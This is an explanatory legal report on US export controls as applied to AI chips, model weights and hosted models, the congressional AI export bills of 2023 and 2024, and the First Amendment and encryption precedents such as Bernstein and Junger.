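# Bills in the US Congress to control AI exports, 2023–2024, and the legal obstacles to controlling software

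## How US export control law works, and where software fits badly

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to civilian products with military uses. In October 2022 it used them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence, by restricting sales of the chips that companies use to train large AI models. During 2023 and 2024 members of both parties in Congress proposed to go further. Some wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet, while others wanted to let the government control exports of the AI models themselves.

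None of the main proposals became law before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Part of the difficulty was legal. Export control law developed around physical goods and suits chips well, but an AI model is a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, its developer can publish it worldwide, and customers can use it from another continent without ever receiving it.

### The statutes and the agency

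American export controls rest mainly on three statutes, which Cremean (2025) compares in *AI Export Controls*. The State Department controls weapons under the Arms Export Control Act. The Treasury runs economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", which matters a good deal for software. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers products with both civilian and military uses, including commercial AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

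ECRA grants broad power, directing the President to control exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, though "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". Cremean argues that the drafters left the Act broad on purpose, with emerging technologies and China in mind. She finds that BIS has used it to place only a few narrow controls on AI software, and thinks this was sensible because most wider controls would not work.

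### The questions an exporter asks

An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", and it usually is. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of August 2026, the rules cover everything physically in the United States, including goods passing through, and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content (25 per cent for most countries, 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted, and any amount for some sensitive items). Certain foreign products made with American technology or software are covered too, which can include a chip that a factory in Taiwan makes for an American company. The main exclusion relevant to software covers most software and information that its owner has published.

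An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. To find out whether it does, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, the export control classification number (ECCN). The first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). For example, 3A090 covers electronic equipment, specifically advanced chips. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence.

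The exporter must next check the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a list entry may require a licence for some groups but not others. China is in Country Group D:5, which faces some of the strictest rules. Finally, the exporter must check who will receive the item and how they will use it, because a forbidden user or use can require a licence even for an EAR99 item that could otherwise go to that country without one.

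### Item, technology, export and release

The difficulty with software starts with the definitions. ECRA, codified in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. Services are not included. "Technology" means information, in any form, that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or manual. BIS defines "software" as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer.

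Under ECRA, an "export" includes shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States "in any manner", including by email. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. When an engineer from Shanghai on a work visa reads controlled source code at her desk in California, that counts as an export to China. If she became a US permanent resident, she would no longer be a foreign person, and her employer would not need a licence.

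BIS's rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code "but not object code", a limit that bears on AI. Source code is the program as a programmer writes it; object code is the version the machine runs, which people can barely read. The distinction makes sense if the worry is that a foreign engineer will learn how the program works.

The definition of "release" follows the same idea. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange these in speech or writing; access alone is not enough. BIS settled much of this wording in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which also listed several activities that are not exports. For example, a company may store an unclassified file on a foreign server if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the company does not deliberately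 keep it in a D:5 country such as China. But anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will release controlled software needs the same permission as for handing over the software.

### Controls on uses, users and people

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can only list items it has thought of, so it also uses end-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item is for, whether or not the item is otherwise controlled for that destination. Under its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, exporters need a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if they know it is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries. The rule's one named example for China is the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. Other end-use controls cover nuclear, missile,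 chemical and biological weapons, and certain supercomputers and chip factories.

These controls are narrower than their titles suggest. The general control on military uses in China covers only specified items, whereas the one for Russia covers everything subject to the EAR. Nearly all of the controls also depend on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to extend them to AI through guidance. It warned in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that supplying advanced chips to a data-centre company may require a licence if the supplier knows that the company will train AI models for Chinese firms. But this applies only if the supplier also knows that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and few suppliers will know that about a customer's customer.

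A separate power, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section of ECRA, lets the government control what "United States persons" do anywhere in the world. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the country. The power does not require an export or an American item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), it applies even when the goods involved are outside the EAR. It can therefore cover services, which the definition of "item" excludes. For example, a US person needs a licence to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that he or she knows may help Chinese military intelligence.

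But Congress limited this power to a closed list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical-weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The list does not include AI. BIS has worked around the list before. To stop Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China, it gave notice that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, and required a licence on that basis. The notice is still in the rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The link between a chip factory and a nuclear weapon is real but indirect, and it is unclear whether a court would accept a similar link for a chatbot.

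BIS can also impose licence requirements on one company at a time. Most of the end-use rules have a clause that lets the bureau tell an exporter that specified transactions now need a licence, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a forbidden use. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed letter", and BIS can send it without publishing a rule or notifying anyone else. Under the control on US persons, BIS may give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. Goods already on their way must stop until the exporter has a licence. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, disclosed in August 2022 that the government had told it to get licences for sales of its best chips to China. BIS published a rule on the subject more than a month later.

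These letters are a powerful tool because they are fast and secret, but the clause that authorises a letter has the same limits as the rule that contains it. Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" of an item, so a letter under that clause cannot cover any other kind of transaction.

### A chip, a file and a query

An American company that ships a top-end AI chip to a commercial buyer in Shanghai needs a licence, even if the buyer is innocent. The chip is a commodity, and therefore an item, with the control list number 3A090. It is subject to the EAR whether it ships from California or from a factory abroad covered by the rules on foreign products. Sending it to Shanghai by aeroplane is an export, and BIS treats it as an export to the final destination even if it passes through another country. Smugglers have broken this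 rule, but the existing definitions are clear enough to identify their shipments as violations.

If the company instead sends the model, it sends a file of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers combine, they are enough to run it. Emailing the file from the United States to Shanghai is an export if the file is an "item". It almost certainly is, but it is hard to say which kind. Weights are a table of numbers rather than a sequence of instructions, so they don't fit well as "software". They are information needed to use the model, which suggests "technology". But technology is supposed to be information about some other item, and the weights are more or less the item itself.

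In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified the unpublished weights of certain advanced models as technology, under a new entry numbered 4E091, in which the E marks technology. Under that classification, a laboratory that gives an employee in San Francisco who is a Chinese national access to the weights makes a deemed export. If weights were instead treated as object code, which they resemble because machines run them and people cannot read them, giving the employee access would not be a deemed export.

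For the email to Shanghai, whether the weights are on the control list matters more than what kind of item they are. BIS announced the end of that rule in May 2025, which left model weights without their own entry on the list. An unpublished file of weights would then most naturally be EAR99, and the company could send it to an ordinary Shanghai business without a licence, unless it knew of a forbidden user or use or had received a letter from BIS. The gap is mostly in the list, because ECRA's definition of an export covers the transfer well enough. But if the company has already published the weights for anyone to download, the EAR normally no longer covers them, so BIS does not control the later email.

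In the last case, the company runs the model in a data centre in Virginia, and a user in Shanghai types a question and gets an answer. Only the question and the answer cross the border. The chip and the weights stay in Virginia, and the user does not see the weights.

When a user sees only a model's answers, it is hard to find an export of the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay about an order against the AI company Anthropic, examines the ways there might be one. It relies on the 2016 rule, in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing, the renting of computers over a network, as a service outside the EAR. On that reasoning, the user has received no part of the model. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) likewise notes that BIS has not broadly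 regulated "mere remote access" to what an item can do.

There are two other plausible arguments for controlling access to hosted models. First, a model's answer is itself exported when it goes to a user abroad. If it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as a design for a missile part, the answer could count as technology in its own right. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised this theory, and the Harvard essay takes it seriously. It would let the government control particular answers, but would do little to justify requiring a licence for every conversation, whatever its subject. The second possible argument comes from a rule of December 2024. BIS now treats a software key, a code that lets a user run a program or a piece of hardware, the same way as the program or hardware it unlocks. A log-in to a hosted model does something similar, but the rule mentions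 software licences and not services, and if the weights need no licence, neither does the key.

The controls on US persons give the firmest answer, because they apply whether or not anything was exported. If the company knows that the user in Shanghai works for Chinese military intelligence, it needs a licence, because its service may benefit a forbidden end user. If the user is a student, a bank or a rival AI laboratory, these controls give no clear ground for requiring a licence.

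BIS's legal authority weakens as exports become less physical. It can control the sale of chips, and has done so. It can probably control the export of a private model, and for a few months it had a rule for doing so. Its authority is doubtful when a user receives only the model's answers, unless that user falls into one of a few named categories. A new statute would make the most difference in this last case.

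### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The bills were meant to extend controls that BIS had introduced in two steps. In October 2022 it put advanced AI chips (3A090) and the computers that contain them (4A090) on the control list for China, and added end-use controls on supercomputers and on the making of advanced chips. A chip fell under this rule only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast but had slower connections. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS concluded that the original controls still let China buy chips that trained AI models almost as well as the best. In October 2023 it therefore dropped the test of connection speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions,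 multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the main threshold of 4,800. A second test covered smaller chips with high performance for their area. BIS also widened the rule from China and Macau to some forty other countries, and set a presumption of denial for buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in a D:5 country, wherever the chips were going (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). These rules governed who could take delivery of chips, but CSIS mentions reports that blacklisted Chinese bodies, including the country's leading nuclear weapons laboratory, were renting chips through the cloud as well as smuggling them in.

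### How a proposal becomes law

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, which then goes to a committee. Export control bills usually go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. Most bills never get past committee. If the committee approves a bill, the full chamber may vote on it, and the other chamber must then pass the same text. The bill becomes law if the President signs it or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A bill that passes the House can still fail in the Senate, where floor time is scarce and minor bills often pass only by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse.

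Each Congress lasts two years. Any bill that has not become law by the end lapses, whatever stage it has reached, and a member who wants to revive it has to introduce it again under a new number. The bills below were introduced in the 118th Congress, which ended on 3 January 2025.

People who want to change export control law look to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so a measure that would never get its own vote in the Senate can become law as part of it. ECRA became law this way, in the defence act that the President signed on 13 August 2018. The NDAA can also amend existing law. ECRA at first let the government control Americans' work for foreign "military intelligence services". The defence act of December 2022 added a comma and the words "security, or", which extended the power to foreign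 military, security or intelligence services in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not use a power that Congress gives it, however. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a BIS proposal, would have applied the wider power, but the rule on US persons in force in August 2026 still covered only military intelligence.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

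The table lists the main proposals by the date their sponsors introduced or published them. Two were outlines that never became bills in that Congress.

| Date | Proposal | Main sponsors | Target | Furthest stage by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CLOUD AI Act (H.R. 4683) | Reps. Jeff Jackson (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Cloud | In House committee, no vote |
| September 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for a US AI Act | Sens. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Models and chips | Outline only |
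| December 2023 | Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act (H.R. 6614) | Rep. Ronny Jackson (Republican) | Reports to Congress on export licences, including those for chips | Passed the House, September 2024 |
| April 2024 | Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks | Sens. Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) | Models, chips and cloud | Outline only |
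| April 2024 | Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152) | Rep. Mike Lawler (Republican) | Cloud | Passed the House, September 2024 |
| May 2024 | ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) | Rep. Michael McCaul (Republican) | Models | Passed House committee, May 2024 |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Sen. Mitt Romney (Republican), with members of both parties | Models, chips and cloud | In Senate committee, no vote |

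## Encryption code in court, and whether publishing software is protected speech

Some of the 2023 and 2024 proposals would have let the government require a licence before a company exported an AI model. Putting a model on the internet for anyone to download in effect exports it to every country, so requiring an export licence would also mean requiring a licence to publish. The First Amendment rarely allows such a requirement. But it is unclear whether the amendment protects model weights, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether computer code in general is speech.

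The closest precedents concern encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a weapon, because its spread would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign communications. President Clinton then moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which regulated it under the EAR. For encryption software alone, Commerce defined "export" to include posting it on a website accessible from abroad. Three Americans who wanted to distribute encryption code sued.

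### How courts test a restriction on speech

Courts apply strict scrutiny to "content-based" restrictions, which target speech for its message. The government must show a compelling interest and a restriction narrowly fitted to it, and most such laws fail. "Content-neutral" restrictions have some other purpose, such as limiting noise, and face intermediate scrutiny, which many laws pass. The usual version of that test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card. Under this test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and may restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

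A prior restraint restricts speech before it occurs, for instance by requiring a permit. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even when they are content-neutral. An official who can refuse a permit for almost any reason can refuse it because he dislikes the applicant, and nobody will be able to prove it. Applicants may therefore censor themselves to stay on good terms with him. A slow decision can do as much damage as a refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court therefore required a licensing scheme to set a short deadline for decisions, allow a quick appeal to a court, and make the censor go to court and prove his case. Export licensing gives officials wide discretion and allows little judicial review, so it does badly on this test if the exports count as speech.

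### Karn: the same code on paper and on disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods. The department replied that it did not control the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code. The department classified the disk as a "defense article", on the same list as tanks and military body armour, so he would need a licence to export it.

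Karn lost *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department puts on the weapons list, so he could not consider whether it was arbitrary to treat the disk and the book differently. The bar did not cover constitutional claims, and in reviewing those he assumed that the disk contained speech. He found the rule content-neutral because the government objected to what foreign intelligence targets could do with the code, not to any idea in it.

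Karn's best argument was that controlling the disk achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or from foreign websites. Richey declined to weigh this argument because the President had decided that the spread of encryption products was harmful, and the court "will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision". He also found it rational to control only the disk, since Karn conceded that typing in the code from the book took more time and effort.

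The ruling has little authority, though almost any export control on software would survive if other courts were this deferential. Karn appealed, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) because the rules had changed, without deciding the constitutional questions. Commerce then refused him under its new rules, and he amended his complaint. Karn explains on his web page, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, that he let the court dismiss the case as moot after the government freed publicly available source code for export in January 2000.

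### Bernstein: a licence to publish

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a political point. US export rules controlled encryption but not "hash functions", which turn an input into a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, and Snuffle showed how to turn any suitable hash function into an encryption system. He asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper on the method, the source code, and instructions in English. The department said he needed a licence for all three. After he sued in 1995, it conceded that the paper did not need one.

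He won repeatedly in the district court, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion began with the licensing standard, which let officials refuse a licence whenever an export might not be "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". She considered this little better than no limit at all. Commerce had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An internal appeal had to finish only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. The scheme therefore failed at least two of the *Freedman* requirements.

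This mattered only if source code was expression. Fletcher held that it was, at least in cryptography, because cryptographers used it to explain their ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. Code was more precise than prose, and a colleague could compile it to test whether the method worked. The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe, can directly control a machine. Fletcher answered that people write source code to be read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove all constitutional protection. She argued that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not give the government the power to license speech.

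Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought that most people want encryption code because it encrypts. He therefore considered exporting it to be conduct, like exporting an encryption machine, which the rules also covered. He thought Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own research, but could not have them struck down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

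This opinion was narrower than the claim people often cite it for, that "code is speech". Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no view on object code, the version that machines run. She also distinguished stopping the flow of scientific ideas from stopping the flow of "encryption products".

The opinion is not binding precedent, even in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. In September 1999 the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in a one-paragraph order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). Karn seems to have overlooked this when he wrote, in June 2000, that two appeals courts now held that source code was protected. The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules and the case went back to the district court, where a government lawyer said in October 2002 that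 the government would not enforce several parts of the remaining rules. He told the judge that officials did not want an email from researchers after each small change to their code, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the case was dismissed for lack of ripeness, meaning that the dispute was too hypothetical to decide.

The district court's August 1997 ruling still stands, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls it the leading case on encryption and free speech. But a district court's ruling does not bind other judges. The withdrawn opinion may still persuade them, because it contains the fullest analysis by any appeals judge of export licensing as a prior restraint. In California, where most leading American AI companies are based, a court deciding whether model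 weights are speech would have no binding *Bernstein* ruling to follow.

### Junger: protected, but not immune

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify five programs, and it told him that four were controlled. He could export the printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it included controlled software. He sued without applying for a licence.

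The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that encryption source code is mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel unanimously reversed. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function was still relevant at a later stage, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate the code.

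That reason has to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. The judges wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them. This test is much more demanding than Richey's approach. The judges could not determine from the existing record which interest outweighed the other.

Of the three encryption cases, only *Junger* produced an appellate ruling on the First Amendment that still stands. The ruling binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it did not strike down the licence requirement. Commerce had changed the rules after oral argument, so the appeals judges sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could challenge the new ones.

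### How the government relaxed the rules

The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, issued the new rules in 2000 as *Revisions to Encryption Items*. They let companies export encryption products of any strength to non-government customers in almost any country, usually after a technical review. Exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea remained banned. Anyone could post public source code online without a review if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. Posting the code did not by itself count as a knowing violation if someone in an embargoed country downloaded it.

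In 2021 BIS stopped requiring email notification for most public encryption code, according to Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items* (2021). Only people who publish "non-standard cryptography" must still notify the government. Publicly available encryption source code is otherwise outside the EAR under BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*.

The government thus gave the plaintiffs most of what they wanted before a higher court could rule on the old scheme, but it did not concede the legal point. BIS still states in its regulations that it controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveys, the argument that won in *Karn*. Officials also still judge licence applications case by case, by the standard that Fletcher thought gave them boundless discretion. ECRA exempts their decisions from the statute under which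 courts ordinarily review federal agencies, but not from constitutional claims. If BIS used the same system to license the publication of AI models, a challenger could repeat much of Bernstein's argument.

### Files for printing guns

The next major dispute was over files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including one for a plastic single-shot pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether publishing them required an export licence. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the rules during the lawsuit. The majority thought that national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company, and did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the files were speech and that the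 licence requirement was a prior restraint.

The Trump administration settled with the company in 2018 and agreed to let it publish, but several states sued and blocked the settlement. In 2020 the government moved export control of most civilian firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce then required a licence to post gun files online if they were ready to use in a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. This rule is a recent precedent for export controls that cover publication on the open internet, although no appeals court has decided whether it violates the First Amendment.

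Meanwhile New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge. The court accepted that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", according to the opinion attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The company distributed many kinds of file, from plain text about gun laws to designs ready for a printer, and had not explained what was expressive about each. It had declined the trial judge's offer of a chance to add the missing facts.

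According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), courts in that circuit now use a new five-factor test to decide whether code is covered. Some gun files may still be protected under the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can persuade judges it is expressive.

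The Third and Sixth Circuits consider the function of code at different stages, which affects who has to prove what. In the Sixth Circuit, under *Junger*, source code is protected from the start, and the government has to justify restricting it. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first explain what its code expresses, and if the publisher fails, the government need not justify anything. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* describes this conflict as one of Defense Distributed's grounds for appeal. The company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in August 2026, opens with a different issue, whether the case should have stayed in Texas, so the Supreme Court could take the case and say little about code.

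New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-184* (2026), shows that the Court asked for a response on 24 September, which usually means that at least one justice is interested. New Jersey then sought an extension to 25 November.

### TikTok v. Garland

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Congress had passed the law in 2024, after courts, relying mainly on statutory grounds, blocked an earlier attempt by President Trump to restrict the app. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government had a content-neutral concern that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million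 Americans. The Court did not rely on the government's other reason, that China might secretly manipulate what people saw, which was harder to call neutral.

The case is the best recent evidence of how the justices treat a security measure aimed at China that also affects speech, although it was not about code or exports and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The justices gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do, and did not insist on proof that it had already misused the data. A government defending controls on AI models would cite that reasoning. It could not assume the same treatment for a restriction that an agency imposed under a broad older statute, because the Court was deferring to a specific judgment by Congress. Cremean nevertheless expects courts to keep upholding agencies' export decisions.

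### Are model weights speech?

Civil-society groups raised this question in 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on models with publicly available weights. In its own comments, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, listed Llama-2 and Stable Diffusion among these models and argued that the government might need to tailor any policy to the First Amendment (CDT 2024). CDT and Mozilla also led a joint comment, which warned that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue" (quoted in Lawfare). NTIA noted the argument in its report.

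The best case for protection starts with how researchers use published weights. They download them to check a developer's claims, look for security flaws, and study how the model produces its answers. A written description can't replace the weights for this work. Fletcher made a similar point about source code, which let other cryptographers build a working copy of a method and try to break it. A developer that releases weights with a technical paper can argue that the weights are part of the research it is publishing.

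The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which supported the encryption lawsuits, argues more broadly that people need access to AI models to express themselves. Karn made a similar argument, calling his disk a "tool of speech" and relying on a case in which the Supreme Court had struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. Richey replied that the tax had singled out the press, whereas the encryption rules did not. A court would probably say the same about a rule on powerful AI models, unless the rule singled out models used for writing or journalism.

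The case against protection, set out in Lawfare, is that weights are very different from the code in the 1990s cases. *Bernstein* and *Junger* both relied on the fact that programmers read source code. Nobody reads weights, and even specialists need software to find out what any group of the numbers does. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, but musicians can read a score, so the analogy does not extend to weights. The fact that scientists study weights does little to show that they are speech, because scientists also learn from viruses and rocks, which nobody considers messages.

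Weights are closer to object code than to source code, and the Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is protected speech. The Second Circuit came closer to deciding that in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It held that code can be speech even though it also operates a machine, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did. Courts may be most likely to rule the same way on weights.

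On balance, the argument that weights are speech in themselves is weak, but there is a stronger case that publishing them can be part of scientific speech. The Third Circuit excluded code with "no actual or intended expressive use" from protection, which leaves room for the second argument. A university that released a small model to support a paper could easily describe an expressive use. A company that released a large model mainly to win customers would find that harder, but could point to the researchers who study the model.

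If a court did treat publication as speech, the government's reason for the rule would matter. A rule meant to stop Chinese hackers from using a model to attack computers is concerned with what the model does, so it is probably content-neutral. A rule meant to stop the model from explaining how to make a biological weapon is less clear. The harm depends on a person reading and understanding the model's answer, so a court might call the rule content-based. The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied more than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, and upheld it.

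A licence requirement for publication would also raise the problem of prior restraint. Fletcher described the national security exception as extremely narrow. The government must prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, which it did not try to do in *Bernstein*. The exception might cover a model shown to give amateurs substantial help in making a pandemic virus, but almost certainly not a general worry that open models help China catch up. Congress could reduce the risk of a court striking down the requirement by defining the covered models precisely, setting firm deadlines, and allowing prompt appeals to a court.

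### Publication and private sale

The speech claim is much weaker when a company sends unpublished weights to one customer abroad. Suppose an American company sells a model to a bank in Shanghai under a contract that forbids the bank to share it. The bank wants to use the model and has no interest in studying it. The sale adds nothing to public discussion, and requiring a licence for it would not stop the company from publishing papers about the model. Even on Fletcher's view, the sale looks like the export of a product.

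Courts have accepted licensing in similar cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a Ninth Circuit case about a company that, without a licence, gave a French firm technical know-how for making missile parts. The Ninth Circuit avoided the constitutional problem by reading the rule to cover only information directly related to weapons, not scientific exchange in general. The information in *Edler* was far easier to read than a file of weights, so weights sold in the same way should have no better claim to protection.

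The buyer's nationality does not determine whether a transfer is protected speech. The Ninth Circuit panel observed that Bernstein had a right to speak whether or not his audience was foreign, and the government did not argue otherwise. Private communication can also be protected. If a Berkeley researcher emails unpublished weights to a co-author in Beijing so that they can check an experiment together, that is the kind of scientific exchange the panel wanted to protect. A licence rule written for commercial sales would cover that email unless it had an exception for research.

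## The exemption for informational materials, and the TikTok rulings

The First Amendment may not protect model weights, but Congress has separately protected some exports of information by statute. In 1988 it barred the President from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to publish or sell an AI model abroad could try to rely on the exemption too, though Congress drafted it before such models existed and later repealed part of the law it refers to.

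### What the exemption covers

Presidents use IEEPA often, and Congress rarely supervises them. By July 2020 they had declared 59 emergencies under the Act, 33 of them still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2020). Congress had never tried to end one, so the limits in the Act itself matter a good deal.

The original Act of 1977 protected personal communications, such as letters and telephone calls, if they did not transfer anything of value. Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988, through the Berman amendment, named after Representative Howard Berman. Officials had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for Cuban publications. The government had usually defended such measures as side effects of an embargo, and courts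 had accepted this. Congress therefore barred the President from regulating informational materials "directly or indirectly".

In 1994 Congress widened the exemption to cover newer media. The clause, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), now applies to imports from and exports to any country, whether or not the trade is commercial, and regardless of the material's format or how it travels. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

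The exemption has three exceptions, which apply only to exports. The President may still restrict material "otherwise controlled for export" under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which dealt with national security. He may also restrict material controlled under section 6, which dealt with foreign policy, but only where the controls serve nonproliferation or counter-terrorism. The third exception is for acts that the espionage laws prohibit, such as passing defence secrets to a foreign government.

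### Why the exemption also limits export controls

The exemption is part of IEEPA, and BIS now acts mainly under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). But IEEPA has also been the legal basis for export controls, because the Export Administration Act of 1979 was temporary and Congress twice let it expire for long periods. *Export Administration Act of 1979, as amended* (2001), a government compilation, records that the Act lapsed from August 1994 to November 2000 and again from August 2001. Each time, the President declared an emergency and kept the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in force under IEEPA. The encryption rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged in the late 1990s were therefore in force under IEEPA.

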